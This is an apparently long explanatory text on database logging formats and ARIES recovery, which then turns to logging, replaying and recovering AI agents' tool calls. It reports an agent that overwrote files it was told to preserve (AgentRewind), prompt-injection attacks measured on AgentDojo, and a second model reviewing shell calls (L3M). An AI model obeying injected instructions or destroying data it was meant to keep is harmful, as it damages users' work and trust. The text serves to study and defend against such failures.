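The formats also have different effects when a replica's data is already slightly wrong. Suppose one gold member is listed as silver on the replica. In statement format, the replica searches its own table for gold members and misses her, so her credit becomes wrong too. In row format, the log contains her new credit, so the replica can apply it without checking her level.

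### Unsafe statements

MySQL classes a statement as *unsafe* if it could have a different effect on a replica. Statements that call RAND() for a random number or UUID() for a new unique identifier are unsafe. An update with a LIMIT clause, such as one that closes any 100 open complaints, is also unsafe because the source and the replica might pick different ones.

A time-dependent operation can be repeatable if the log supplies the time. MySQL logs the time a statement began, and the function NOW() uses this logged time on the replica. SYSDATE() normally reads the replica's own clock when it executes, so MySQL treats it as unsafe.

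According to MySQL's manual, the server logs an unsafe statement as rows when it is using mixed format. In statement format, it logs the statement itself and issues a warning. The replica's data may then differ from the source's, and an administrator who overlooks the warning may not find out for a long time.

A log in row format still contains some statements. MySQL always logs commands such as CREATE TABLE and ALTER TABLE as statements, according to its description of its logging options. These commands change the structure of a table, not just the values in its rows. A reviewer needs these statements to interpret the row records, which by default identify columns by position and omit their names. If somebody inserts a column before "credit", the old position of "credit" refers to a different column from then on.

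Switching formats can also violate the condition on the starting state. Suppose a program puts the customers who deserve a refund into a temporary table, then credits their accounts. In row format, the log can omit the temporary table because the replica needs only the final credits. If the server then switched to statement format, the next statement might refer to a table that the replica had never created. MySQL's manual rules out switching from mixed to statement format while the server is running because of these omitted temporary tables.

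### The decline of the statement format

MySQL made the row format its default in version 5.7 because it "provides safe logging in all cases" (*WL#8313*). According to MySQL's manual, version 8.0.34 deprecated the setting that lets administrators choose a format.

The 8.4 manual still recommends the mixed format for most users, as the best combination of data integrity and performance. But the 9.7 manual tells users to expect the setting to be removed, leaving only the row format.

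That has not happened yet. MySQL's list of variables removed in version 26.7, the first numbered by release date (July 2026), does not include the format setting. But the Change Stream Applier, a new optional component for applying changes on replicas, works only with the row format. Oracle (2026), which develops MySQL, plans to release version 26.10 in October.

Re-execution works well when a system's developers control which operations can run and can make sure that they are deterministic, as with command logging in VoltDB. It is risky when users can submit whatever they like, as in MySQL.

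### From rows back to statements

A database can always determine what changes a statement makes to rows by running it. If the statement is deterministic, anyone with the same starting state can do this too. Nobody can reliably infer the statement from the row changes, because different statements can make the same changes.

In the notation of *BarQL*, a change M turns the state v₀ into v₁ = M(v₀). A row-level log of the refund records v₀ = 40 and v₁ = 65, but the reviewer wants to know M, which could be "add 25", "set the credit to 65" or "multiply the credit by 1.625". From a starting credit of 50, these would give 75, 65 and 81.25, but from 40 they all give 65, so the log doesn't show which one was applied.

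Row records also omit the condition that selected the rows. If 5,000 customers each received 10 dollars, the statement may have selected gold members, customers who joined before 2020, or 5,000 individual account numbers. A reviewer who wants to know whether the loyalty program wrongly left somebody out needs the condition, because a customer who received nothing has no row record.

Row format also omits attempts that changed nothing. Suppose an agent tries to delete all refunds above 1,000 dollars, and there are none. MySQL logs the attempt in statement format, because the statement could have changed something, but not in row format, because no row changed. A manager would probably still want to know what the agent had tried to do.

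This limit applies to MySQL when a server receives row changes from another server's log, which MySQL calls a *row injection*. In row or mixed format, the server applies the changes and logs them as rows. In statement format, it reports an error and does not execute them, as the table in MySQL's manual shows. This is because the server has no original statement to log.

Oracle's own database comes with a tool that does construct statements from a log. The tool, LogMiner, reads the database's redo log and presents each change as SQL. For the refund, its output would look roughly like this, with the row's address in place of the dots:

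`UPDATE customers SET credit = 65 WHERE credit = 40 AND ROWID = '...'`

LogMiner also constructs a statement that reverses the change, which helps when repairing a few rows after a mistake. But the statement it shows for the original change may be one that no program sent. The refund procedure may have used "credit + 25" rather than a fixed value, and a single statement that changed 5,000 rows appears as 5,000 separate statements.

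A reviewer who mistook LogMiner's reconstruction for the original might report a bug that the refund procedure does not have. The reconstruction sets the credit to a fixed 65, which could overwrite money that another program had just added.

In practice, reviewers can often make a good guess. If 5,000 credits each rise by exactly 10 dollars in the same transaction, one statement probably caused it. The shop can also make guessing unnecessary by designing its tables to record the details of each operation. If only the refund procedure can write to the refunds table, and each new row includes the order number and the amount, then a row-level log contains enough to identify refund(7714, 25).

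The same limit applies one level higher, where a logged tool call doesn't show why the agent made it. The call refund(7714, 25) is identical whether the agent wanted to return a duplicate charge or calm an angry customer. The reason has to come from another record, such as the customer's complaint or a note by the agent.

### Keeping the statement beside the rows

Because a statement cannot be reconstructed with certainty from the rows it changed, some databases log both. MariaDB, a fork of MySQL, can add the original query to a row-format log. This option is on by default, according to MariaDB's *binary log formats*. MySQL has a similar option that is off by default.

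The replica applies the row changes and does not execute the added query, so even an unsafe query, such as one that uses a random number or reads the clock, does no harm here. The rows already hold its results. Adding the query makes the log slightly larger, which seems worthwhile if people will read the log. MySQL's standard tool for reading the log prints row changes as encoded text unless the user asks it to decode them, and even the decoded rows do not include the condition that selected them.

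With both records, a reviewer can see that the query was meant to add 10 dollars to each gold member's credit, and which customers received how much. The query does not replace a record of the refund procedure's name, the agent's tool call or the reason for the change.

PostgreSQL lets an application add that kind of information itself with the function pg_logical_emit_message, which writes an arbitrary message into the write-ahead log. The application can make the message part of a transaction, in which case programs that decode the log receive it only if the transaction commits. The shop could use this to write "duplicate charge, order 7714, agent run 58" in the same transaction that raises the credit.

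MariaDB's note deserves more trust than PostgreSQL's because MariaDB's server copies the query it received, whereas PostgreSQL accepts any text from the application and does not compare it with the changed rows. A faulty program could write "order 7714" while refunding order 7741, and PostgreSQL would store the message and the refund together without an error.

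## How ARIES combines physical and logical records

ARIES, the recovery method that Mohan and colleagues published in 1992, repeats changes page by page and reverses them as operations. It repeats changes page by page because a page image can repair a page in any condition, while a database can run operations such as "add 25" only on consistent data. Reversing the refund as an operation, by subtracting 25, keeps the loyalty program's 10 dollars, which restoring a page image cannot do. Sauer (2019) notes in *Modern techniques for transaction-oriented database recovery* that the vast majority of commercial database systems use ARIES.

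### Naming the page but not the bytes

An ARIES log record names the page that changed and typically describes the change within that page as an operation. The usual term for this is *physiological* logging, a blend of "physical" and "logical". For the refund, it falls between the other two kinds of record:

| Type of record | The refund |
|---|---|
| Physical | Page 12, byte 96: 28 before, 41 after |
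| Physiological | Page 12, row 7: add 25 to the credit |
| Logical | Customer 58: add 25 to the credit |

The row number refers to a small table inside the page, which gives the current position of each row. If the database moves the customer's row within page 12, it updates this table, so the log record still leads to her credit. The database does not have to log the move, or details it can recalculate, such as the amount of free space on the page.

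IMS, an older IBM database, logged and locked ranges of bytes, so it could not move rows around freely. According to Mohan and colleagues, its users frequently had to run maintenance programs to deal with scattered free space, which made the data less available.

An operation that affects several pages generally needs a record for each of them. For example, adding a row to the refunds table changes the page that holds the row and a page in every index that lists it. Separate records take more space than a single logged command, but they let the system repair each page without reading any other.

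### The number in the page

Each page stores a *log sequence number*, which the system uses for the write-ahead rule. During recovery, the system also uses this number to check whether the page already contains a change. It applies the change only if the page's number is lower than the log record's, and then sets the page's number to the record's.

This comparison ensures that an operation takes effect exactly once, even if recovery submits it many times. Without it, redoing "add 25" would pay the customer again on every attempt. Lomet, Tzoumas and Zwilling (2011), in *Implementing Performance Competitive Logical Recovery*, call the comparison an idempotence test.

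The comparison is reliable only if the log lists the changes to a page in the order they happened. A transaction that changes a page therefore holds a *latch*, a very brief lock on the page, until it has added the log record and stored the new number. It then releases the latch so that other transactions can use the page, but it may keep its lock on the row until it ends.

The page also has to be whole. A torn page can have a new log sequence number in one sector and old rows in another, so recovery would skip changes that the page is missing. PostgreSQL's page images protect against this.

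### A crash between two credits

Suppose the refund and the loyalty program overlap. The refund transaction raises the credit from 40 to 65 but has not yet added its row to the refunds table when the system writes page 12 to disk. The loyalty program then adds its 10 dollars and commits, and the power fails.

| Number | Transaction | Log record |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Refund | Page 12, row 7: add 25 to the credit |
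| 102 | Loyalty program | Page 12, row 7: add 10 to the credit |
| 103 | Loyalty program | Commit |

All three records are in the log on disk. The write-ahead rule guarantees this for record 101 because the page with 65 has reached the disk, and for the other two because the loyalty program has committed. The correct credit after recovery is 50 dollars, the original 40 plus the committed 10.

Recovery begins with the *analysis* pass, in which the system reads the log forward from the last checkpoint. An ARIES checkpoint logs a list of unfinished transactions and a list of pages with changes that may not have reached the disk, while other transactions continue. Unlike an Informix checkpoint, it does not force changed pages onto the disk. During the analysis pass, the system updates both lists from the later log records. If the last checkpoint came just before record 101, the system finds that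 the refund is unfinished and that page 12 may lack changes from record 101 onward.

In the *redo* pass, the system reads forward from record 101 and applies any missing changes. Page 12 has the number 101, so the system skips record 101. It applies record 102, which brings the credit to 75, and has nothing to apply for the commit. The database is now as it was when the power failed, with the refund half done.

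In the *undo* pass, the system works backward through the records of unfinished transactions. It subtracts 25 from 75 and logs the subtraction as record 104.

| Step | Credit | Number in page 12 |
|---|---|---|
| On disk after the crash | 65 | 101 |
| Redo skips record 101 | 65 | 101 |
| Redo applies record 102 | 75 | 102 |
| Undo reverses record 101 and logs record 104 | 50 | 104 |

Restoring the before image of 40 would instead have erased the loyalty program's committed 10 dollars.

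The redo part of a record can safely be a value, though. Record 102 could contain the after image, 75, because redo follows the original order and 75 was the correct value at that point. Mohan and colleagues give an example in which a value starts at 0, transaction T1 adds 1, T2 adds 2, T1 rolls back and T2 commits, so the result should be 2. System R did not log rollbacks and would leave out T1's change during recovery, so an after image from T2 would wrongly produce 3. ARIES logs the rollback, so recovery produces 1, then 3, then 2.

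### Why recovery repeats changes it will undo

If page 12 had reached the disk with only the original 40, the redo pass would add the 25 dollars and the undo pass would subtract them. Mohan and colleagues call this *repeating history*. Lomet and colleagues point out that the phrase can mislead, because the system applies only the changes that are missing from the disk, though it does so for every transaction, including those it is about to undo.

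Redoing only the committed changes can leave a page with the wrong value, though it looks more efficient and several systems worked that way. Suppose the page on disk has a credit of 40 and the number 100. The system skips the unfinished refund, record 101, and applies record 102, which gives the correct credit of 50 and changes the page's number to 102. It then checks whether to undo the refund. Since 102 is higher than 101, the page appears to contain the refund, so the system subtracts 25 and leaves the customer with 25 dollars instead of 50.

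Undoing first causes a different error. If the page has a credit of 65 and the number 101, the system subtracts 25 and changes the number to 104. During redo, it skips record 102 because the page's number is higher, so the loyalty credit is lost.

Applying each method to the three possible states of the page gives these final credits:

| Page 12 on disk after the crash | ARIES | Redo committed changes, then undo | Undo, then redo committed changes |
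|---|---|---|---|
| Credit 40, number 100 | 50 | **25** | 50 |
| Credit 65, number 101 | 50 | 50 | **40** |
| Credit 75, number 102 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both alternatives give the right result in two cases out of three, so a developer could easily miss the fault in testing. Mohan and colleagues found the undo-first version in a 1987 textbook on database recovery.

DB2, another IBM database, could safely redo only committed changes because it locked whole pages. In DB2, the loyalty program would have had to wait for the refund to end before changing anything on page 12. This would have caused too much waiting for indexes, so DB2 could divide an index page into 2 to 16 parts and keep a separate number for each. That took up space and did not suit rows of varying length. Because ARIES repeats history, it needs only one number per page. The undo pass does not need to check that number, because every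 logged change is present after the redo pass.

### Recording the reversal

Record 104 is a *compensation log record*. It describes the reversal ("page 12, row 7: subtract 25") and contains the number of the transaction's next record to undo, if any. ARIES never undoes a compensation record, so the record needs only a redo part.

Suppose the power fails again just after the page with 50 has reached the disk. Record 104 shows that record 101 has already been reversed and that the refund transaction has nothing left to undo. Without it, the next recovery would treat the refund as unfinished and subtract another 25 dollars. If the page with 50 had not reached the disk, redo would apply record 104 like any other change.

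The pointer to the next record matters more in longer transactions. Suppose an agent's transaction makes three refunds and fails before committing, and the power fails during the rollback:

| Log record | Content | Next record to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 201, 202, 203 | Three refunds | |
| 204 | Reversal of 203 | 202 |
| *Power failure* | | |
| 205 | Reversal of 202 | 201 |
| 206 | Reversal of 201 | None |

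After the failure, the system reads record 204 and continues with record 202. The log will contain one compensation record for each refund, however often the power fails. DB2 and Tandem's Encompass database undid compensation records too and logged those undos, so in the worst case the number of records grew exponentially with repeated failures. Mohan and colleagues say that such problems had seriously affected real customers. Because ARIES limits the number of records, a computer with little log space can reserve enough to roll back all running transactions.

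The system writes the same records when a transaction rolls back during normal operation. A transaction can also roll back just to a *savepoint* it set earlier and then continue. For example, an agent's transaction might add a refund, fail to add a second row because that row's identifier already exists, and then go on to something else. The log keeps the abandoned steps and their reversals as well as the changes that lasted.

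A reviewer who stopped reading at record 101 would therefore conclude that the customer received 25 dollars. To find out whether a change lasted, the reviewer has to look for a commit and any compensation record that reverses it. ARIES makes this fairly easy because each record contains its transaction's ID and a pointer to that transaction's previous record.

Some changes must remain even if the transaction that made them rolls back. If a transaction extends a file to make room for new rows, other transactions may store rows there before the first one ends, and undoing the extension could destroy their data. When the extension is complete, the system writes a dummy compensation record that points to the transaction's last record from before the extension. If the transaction later rolls back, the system follows this pointer and skips the extension's log records, so the extension stays in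 place.

Compensation records cover only the database, so the shop would still have to correct any email that the refund tool had already sent.

### Reversing a change that has moved

The refund's row did not move, so the system could undo the refund on page 12. But data can move to another page before the transaction that wrote it has ended. Suppose the refund transaction adds an entry for order 7714 to page 10 of an index. The page fills up, and another transaction splits it and moves the entry to page 20. If the refund then rolls back, the system searches the index for order 7714, finds the entry on page 20 and deletes it there. Mohan and colleagues call this *logical undo*. The compensation record names page 20, so a later recovery can repeat the deletion without searching.

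When a transaction rolls back, a value it changed should sometimes stay as it is. Databases keep a rough map of how full each page is, for example in steps of 25%. In a case that Mohan and colleagues describe, one transaction fills a page from 23% to 27%, which changes the map entry from 0% to 25%. A second transaction then fills the page to 35%. If the first one rolls back, the page is 31% full, so the entry should stay at 25%. Restoring the old value would wrongly set it to 0%. The system therefore recalculates the entry from the page's current state.

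Redo can work on individual pages because it repeats changes in their original order. When the system reaches a record whose change is missing from a page, that page is in the same state as when the change was first made. The system can therefore reapply the change correctly even if the rest of the database is still inconsistent. It does not have to search an index, which might be half updated. It can repair many pages at once, or restore a single damaged page from a backup and apply only the records for that page.

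Undo has to work at a higher level because other transactions have made changes since the original update, so the old page or value may no longer be correct. The redo pass has already repaired the indexes by the time undo begins, so the system can search them safely.

Logical undo makes rollback harder when part of the database is unavailable. DB2's undo always changed the same page as the original update, so DB2 could write the compensation records in advance and apply them once the disk was back online. With logical undo in an index, the system cannot predict which page it will have to change, so it may have to postpone the rollback and keep the transaction's locks until the index is available again.

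Sauer used the independence of pages to let a shop's database reopen sooner. A database usually stays closed until recovery is complete, which he says can take several hours. His *instant restart* opens it right after the analysis pass. Each log record also points to the previous record for the same page, so when a new transaction needs page 12, the system applies only that page's records. If the new transaction needs the customer's credit, which the unfinished refund has locked, the system undoes the refund first. The redo and undo actions are the same as in ARIES, but new transactions determine their order.

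### What "semantics" means in the name

ARIES stands for "Algorithm for Recovery and Isolation Exploiting Semantics". *Isolation* means keeping transactions from interfering with one another, and *semantics* means the properties of their operations. The most important property here is that additions and subtractions *commute*, meaning they give the same result in any order.

Let M₁ be "add 25", M₂ be "add 10" and v₀ be the original credit. Because M₁ and M₂ commute, M₂(M₁(v₀)) = M₁(M₂(v₀)). Applying the inverse of M₁ to both sides gives

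M₁⁻¹(M₂(M₁(v₀))) = M₂(v₀).

Undoing the refund after the loyalty program has run leaves the same credit as if the refund had never happened. With v₀ = 40, the credit is 50 in both cases.

Most databases would lock the customer's row for the refund and make the loyalty program's credit wait. ARIES also works with locks that let several transactions add to or subtract from the same value before any of them commits. Mohan and colleagues had banks in mind, where many transactions update the balance of the same branch and would otherwise have to queue.

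The special locks would be wrong for operations that do not commute. Suppose the loyalty program increases the credit by 10% instead. The refund raises the credit from 40 to 65 dollars, and the bonus then raises it to 71.50. Undoing the refund leaves 46.50, but a 10% bonus on the original 40 gives only 44. Similarly, an order for 60 dollars would succeed with a credit of 65, and undoing the refund would then leave the customer 20 dollars in debt. The database has to make both the bonus and the order wait until the refund ends.

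ARIES does no semantic logging in the sense of recording why a change was made. A refund of a duplicate charge and a fraudulent credit of 25 dollars have the same semantics for ARIES, because both commute with the loyalty program's 10 dollars. ARIES's designers needed to know which operations could safely overlap, and recording the purpose of each operation would not have helped with that.

### Making redo logical as well

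A log record that names page 12 is of little use to a server that stores the same row on page 31. Lomet and colleagues therefore studied recovery from log records that identify a row only by its table and key. The work was part of Deuteronomy, a project that split a database into a transaction component, which handles locking and the main log, and a data component, which assigns each row to a page. The transaction component does not have access to the page numbers, so it cannot log them.

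This also lets a main database on disk and a replica on flash memory apply the same records, even if their block sizes differ.

To redo "customer 58: add 25", the data component looks up the customer in an index, reads the page with her row and compares the number stored on the page with the log record's number. The lookup works only if the index is sound, so the indexes can't be repaired during the main redo pass, as they are in ARIES. The data component therefore keeps its own log of changes to the structure of its indexes, such as page splits, and repairs them before that pass begins.

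Speed is a bigger problem. An ARIES system can often use the page number in a log record to determine that the page needs no repair, and so avoid reading it from disk. Without page numbers in the main log, the system has to read every page changed since the last checkpoint. Lomet and colleagues solved this by having the data component regularly log which pages have changed and which it has written to disk. So the database as a whole still logs physical information, but each server logs it for its own storage.

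To compare the two kinds of recovery, they modified Microsoft's SQL Server 2008 so that one log contained the information for both. They filled a table with 100 million rows, about 3.5 gigabytes, and ran transactions that updated random rows. They crashed the server about 40,000 updates after the last checkpoint and recovered from the same log both ways, with memory caches from 64 to 2,048 megabytes.

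With a 512-megabyte cache, the lists of changed pages cut the time for logical redo by 65%, and reading pages in advance cut it by a further 20%. Logical redo with the lists took practically the same time as SQL Server's physiological redo when neither method read pages in advance. When both did, the times were still close, except with the largest cache, where logical redo was about 15% slower. Waiting for index pages accounted for 16% of the time with the smallest cache and 2% with the largest.

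The lists save more time when checkpoints are further apart. When the interval was five times the usual length, the time for logical redo without lists grew in proportion to the log, but with lists it only about doubled, as it did for SQL Server's method.

The random updates made the test hard for both methods because they spread the changes over as many pages as possible. But the single index took up only about 7 megabytes and fitted into even the smallest cache. A database whose indexes do not fit into memory could recover more slowly, although Lomet and colleagues consider small indexes the normal case. The shared log still contained page numbers, which the logical method ignored, so the experiment does not show whether omitting them would speed up normal operation.

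Logical redo seems worthwhile when servers need to store the same data differently. For a single server, Sauer argues for keeping physiological logging, partly because it works with any data structure and does not need a key for each row. His prototype, FineLine, has no separate database file and stores all data in a log indexed by page number. It reads a page by assembling it from its log records. When the data fitted into memory, FineLine was about twice as fast as a prototype based on ARIES.

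## Raw tool calls as the record of an agent's changes

An agent's tool calls look much like the commands that VoltDB reruns to rebuild a database. Rerunning tool calls is much riskier, because many of their effects are outside any database the shop could reset first.

### Rerunning a call on a live system

VoltDB reruns its commands from an old snapshot, but the shop's agent works on a live system. By the time somebody reruns the agent's log, the credit is 75, the refunds table has a row for order 7714, and the customer has read her email. Calling the refund tool again would raise the credit to 100, add a second row and send a second email, unless the tool checks for earlier refunds. The shop could restore its database to just before the refund, but it would lose every purchase made since, and the customer would still have the first email.

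Calls that only read data are harmless to repeat, but they may return a different result. A call that looked up the customer's credit returned 40 before the refund and would return 75 now.

Balakrishnan and colleagues compare four established ways of surviving failures and argue that agents break the assumptions of each:

| Method | What it needs | Why agents don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead logging | Transactions with a known structure that the system can redo and undo | Actions can be any code, with no schema and no undo |
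| Replication, where several servers run the same commands | A complete, separate copy of the data on each server, and deterministic commands | Agents act on shared outside services, and their behavior varies |
| Checkpoints | Data that the system can save and reload | Nobody can save and reload all the outside services |
| Durable workflows, which record uncertain results and reuse them after a crash | Steps and compensating actions that a developer defined in advance | A language model chooses each step as it goes along |

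The argument is strongest for agents that write and run their own code. A support agent whose only tool issues refunds is much closer to a durable workflow. Its developer knows in advance that the tool adds credit, and can write a second tool that removes the same amount. The developer's choice of tools therefore strongly affects how useful a log of calls is for recovery.

### Narrow and opaque calls

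A call is *narrow* if a reader can work out what it can change from its name and arguments, and *opaque* otherwise. For example, refund(order=7714, amount=25) is narrow because anyone who knows the refund tool can work out which customer received money and how much. The call run_script("fix_refunds.py") is opaque because it might refund one order or a thousand, and it does not identify any customer. Reading the script later helps only if nobody has edited it since.

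Some agents write the code themselves and include it in the call, so the log contains the full code. But the code may not be enough to show what changed. If it refunds every order that a search returns, the reviewer also needs to know which orders the search returned when it ran.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that overwrote files it was supposed to preserve, through an opaque call. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and produce a catalog of image files. Six of the files had been deliberately damaged to test whether the library would reject them, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which made the program replace each file it could not read with a valid image. The agent later made new damaged files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents did not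 match the originals.

A reader of the log would probably not expect a command for making a catalog to overwrite the catalog's source files. Unlike a before image, the command also contained nothing that could be used to restore them.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon that treats narrow and opaque calls differently. Each tool has a list of the kinds of access it uses, such as writing to the agent's own folders or contacting websites. The system uses this list to determine whether it can undo the tool's effects and whether the agent's permissions limit what the tool can reach. If either is true, L3M classes the tool as "tame" and lets the agent use it freely.

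For example, L3M can undo a file edit because it saves the old contents first. It cannot undo an upload to a shared code repository, but the agent can upload only to repositories that a human has approved. The shell, which accepts almost any command, meets neither condition, so by default a second language model reviews every shell call before it runs. If an agent tries to search its files with a shell command, the reviewer may suggest L3M's own search tool instead. Using the search tool also makes the log easier to read, because a call to it cannot change anything.

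To measure the effect of these limits, Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each task.

| Setup | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with the shell, without review | 41.7% |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% |

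Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. That figure counts tasks. Tame tools had 18 successful attempts to the shell's 34, which is closer to half. Agents currently lose a lot of ability without opaque calls, although L3M is new and its developers have not yet tuned it.

Review made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved, but each reviewed call needed about 2.6 extra model calls and typically took another 8.6 seconds. About 90% of shell calls received a final verdict of "safe". The agent replaced about 6% with tame tools and withdrew a further 2%. The experiment did not test whether anyone could replay a run or work out from the log what had changed.

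### The call, the result and the gap between them

A log can record a tool call alone or with its result, such as "refunded, credit now 65" or "order not found". Without the result, a reviewer cannot tell whether the refund succeeded. A logged VoltDB command has the same limitation. A playback program also has no recorded result to return when the agent requests the refund again.

A system can only log the result after the tool has finished, so the call and the result are usually separate entries. LogAct, the system that Balakrishnan and colleagues built, writes them in this order:

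1. The *intention* contains the command that the model wants to run.
2. *Votes* contain the verdicts of any programs that check the command.
3. A *commit* or an *abort* contains the decision.
4. If the decision was a commit, LogAct runs the command and then logs the *result*.

LogAct commits to a command before running it, whereas a database commits a transaction once its changes are complete. A LogAct commit entry for a refund therefore doesn't prove that the refund was made.

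Suppose the agent's computer fails after the commit entry and before the result. The refund could have reached any of three stages, and the log would look the same in each case:

| What had happened | If the system calls the tool again | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The customer is refunded correctly | She gets no refund |
| The credit rose, but no email went out | She is paid twice and gets one email | She has the right credit but no email |
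| The credit rose and the email went out | She is paid twice and gets two emails | Everything is correct |

No fixed rule works in all three cases. LogAct tries to run each command at most once. When the part that executes commands restarts, it adds a special entry to the log. The entry prompts the model to start the recovery, and the commands the model proposes go through the same votes as any others.

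L3M has the same gap. It logs each action before starting it, so it can restore the agent's conversation after a crash. But Eisenach and colleagues state that if a crash happens after a call has had an outside effect but before L3M records the result, the call may still need to be reconciled or safely retried.

In the shop, the recovering agent could look for order 7714 in the refunds table. The tool adds the refund row and raises the customer's credit in a single transaction, so if the row is there, she has received the credit. To find out whether the email was sent, the agent would need access to the email service's list of sent messages.

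The shop could also make the refund tool safe to call twice. The agent would give each request a unique number, and the tool would store that number in the same transaction as the refund. If a second call arrived with the same number, the tool would return the earlier result without paying again. ARIES similarly uses the log sequence number stored in each page to avoid reapplying a change. This protection is easy to add to a narrow tool, but a script that changes several outside services would need it in each one.

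### An oversight in System R

Database researchers had run into the email problem by 1981. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, describes an example program that transfers money between two bank accounts. The program takes the money from one account, adds it to the other, writes a row to a history table and displays the message "TRANSFER DONE" before it commits.

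System R could undo all three database changes but not the message. Programs sent their messages directly to the terminal through the operating system, and System R did not log them. If the power failed after the message appeared but before the commit, recovery would reverse the transfer even though the user had already seen a message saying it was done.

Gray and colleagues called this "a major design error". They concluded that the system has to log a transaction's messages and coordinate their delivery with the commit, as commercial systems already did.

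The shop can follow this advice by having the refund tool store the text of the email in a table, in the same transaction as the credit. A separate program sends the email after the transaction commits. If the transaction rolls back, the database removes the stored text too, so no customer reads about a refund she did not get. The sending program could still fail just after sending an email and send it again when it restarts, but a duplicate email does much less harm than a duplicate payment.

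This works because a single tool controls both the credit and the email. If the agent instead calls a refund tool from one company and an email tool from another, the two calls are not committed together, so each takes effect on its own.

### Recovery with a log of intentions

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct's recovery on a task that involved no outside payments or messages. An agent had to calculate a checksum for each of 2,000 folders in a large codebase, which normally took one to two minutes. The researchers repeated the task until the eighth run exceeded a three-minute limit, then started a second agent to take over.

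The slow agent had finished 1,184 folders. The recovery agent received the list of the slow agent's intentions without the results, so it had to read the output file to see how far the work had got. It also noticed that the old code listed and sorted every file in a folder before processing any of them, which was slow because the files were on a network drive. It wrote a faster version and tested it on one folder. Inspecting the log and files, finding the problem and testing the new code took 31 seconds. The new code then processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

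The test shows that an agent can pick up another agent's work from a log of calls, but not how often this succeeds, because it covers a single run, which the researchers chose because it was slow. The instructions also told the recovery agent to fix any obvious cause of slowness. The task was also easy to resume, because the output file showed which folders were finished and calculating a checksum twice does no harm.

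The two programs may also have calculated different checksums for the same folder. A checksum can depend on the order in which a program reads the files, and the new code listed them differently. The recovery agent found 2,001 lines in the final file, but Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report whether the old and new code gave the same checksums for the folders already finished. If the checksums differed, the file would contain two incompatible kinds.

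LogAct's log is small by the standards of agents. When an agent took 30 seconds to write, compile and run a short program, the log took up about 80 kilobytes. About 70 of these were the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives at the start. With each later request to the model, LogAct logs only what is new. The remaining 10 kilobytes are still much more than the 55 bytes Malviya measured for a VoltDB command, because LogAct also logs the model's responses and the results.

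Other agents can use a log like this while the work is still in progress. Balakrishnan and colleagues had six agents add missing type information to a large body of code. When a supervising agent read their logs and passed on useful discoveries, the group finished 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens, the units in which models process text.

### Stopping a call before it runs

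LogAct logs what an agent intends to do before the agent does it, so a program can block a bad call. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data an agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. They used a 2024 model that often followed such instructions.

| Checks on each intention | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
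| None | 48.2% | 81.4% |
| Fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed rules that a language model can overrule | 1.4% | 78.4% |

The attacks that still succeeded needed only a text reply, so the rules had no action to block. The rules would probably work less well elsewhere, because the researchers created them by having a language model study the tested model's runs on this benchmark.

When a program checks a call in advance, the state may change before the call runs. Suppose a customer has 30 dollars of credit and an agent wants to deduct 25. The check passes, but another program spends 20 dollars before the deduction runs, so the deduction takes the credit below zero. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore advise checking whether the command itself is safe, for example whether it locks the credit and deducts the money only if there is enough. A developer can build this safeguard into a narrow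 tool once, but with opaque code the checking program has to look for it every time.

### Playing back the agent's side

Playback avoids repeated effects because it does not call the tools. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system built around this kind of replay. ActiveGraph uses *event sourcing*, which means it stores every event and calculates the current state from those events, as one can calculate a bank balance from a list of deposits and withdrawals.

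In ActiveGraph, the calculated state is a network of linked objects, such as a claim and the document that supports it. Small programs called *behaviors* react to changes in this network. A behavior may call a model or a tool, and whatever it does becomes a new event. An event can also include a reference to the earlier event that triggered it, so a reviewer can trace a refund call back to the complaint that led to it.

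ActiveGraph stores each model response under a hash of the full request, and each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. If a behavior makes the same request during replay, it gets the stored response. In *strict* mode, the system runs all the behaviors again and compares the new events with the recorded ones, stopping at the first difference. This catches a behavior that reads the clock, for instance, because the time will have changed.

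The same tool call, with the same arguments, can return different responses during a run. If the agent looks up the customer's credit before and after the refund, it gets 40 and then 65. To return the right response each time, a playback program also has to track its position in the run, which *Repair or Resample?* lists as one of its conditions for a faithful replay.

Nakajima demonstrates the system with a program that researches three companies for an investor. One run produced 671 events, including those from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produced an identical log. The model and tool responses came from files supplied with the program, so the demonstration shows that the replay mechanism works but not how well it works with live services. Nakajima does not measure how well ActiveGraph's agents perform.

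One claim in the demonstration is that revenue at a company named Northwind grew by 28% to 42 million dollars. A reader can trace this claim to a document and to the model call that extracted it. The replay will produce the same claim every time, whether or not the document is correct. Likewise, playback of the refund will return "credit now 65" even if somebody at the shop reversed the refund an hour later. Playback reproduces what the agent saw, which helps to explain why the agent acted as it did, but it doesn't show how much credit the customer has now.

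ActiveGraph can also *fork* a run, which means copying its events up to a chosen point and continuing differently from there. Repeating the shared part requires no new model calls. If a run has 200 steps and the developer changes a setting at step 150, the system makes new calls only from that step onward.

After that point, however, the tools are live again. Suppose the shop forks the agent's run just before the refund, to see what would have happened had it offered 20 dollars instead of 25. Unless the shop replaces the refund tool with a harmless copy, the customer will receive another 20 dollars. Nakajima acknowledges that a tool with outside effects changes the world when it first runs, and that only the record of the change can be replayed.

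### Sending the agent back but not the world

AgentRewind combines playback with restoration so that an agent can abandon a failed approach. It logs every model call and tool call. The record of a tool call contains its name, arguments, result and any error, along with references to the versions of the agent's files saved before and after the call.

When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier step and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then rebuilds the conversation up to that step from the log, without calling the model or running any tools, and restores the files to the matching version. It adds the note to the conversation, and the agent continues live. In the example of the damaged image files, this brought back the six originals that the agent had overwritten and kept its earlier repairs. The agent then used the right setting and completed the task.

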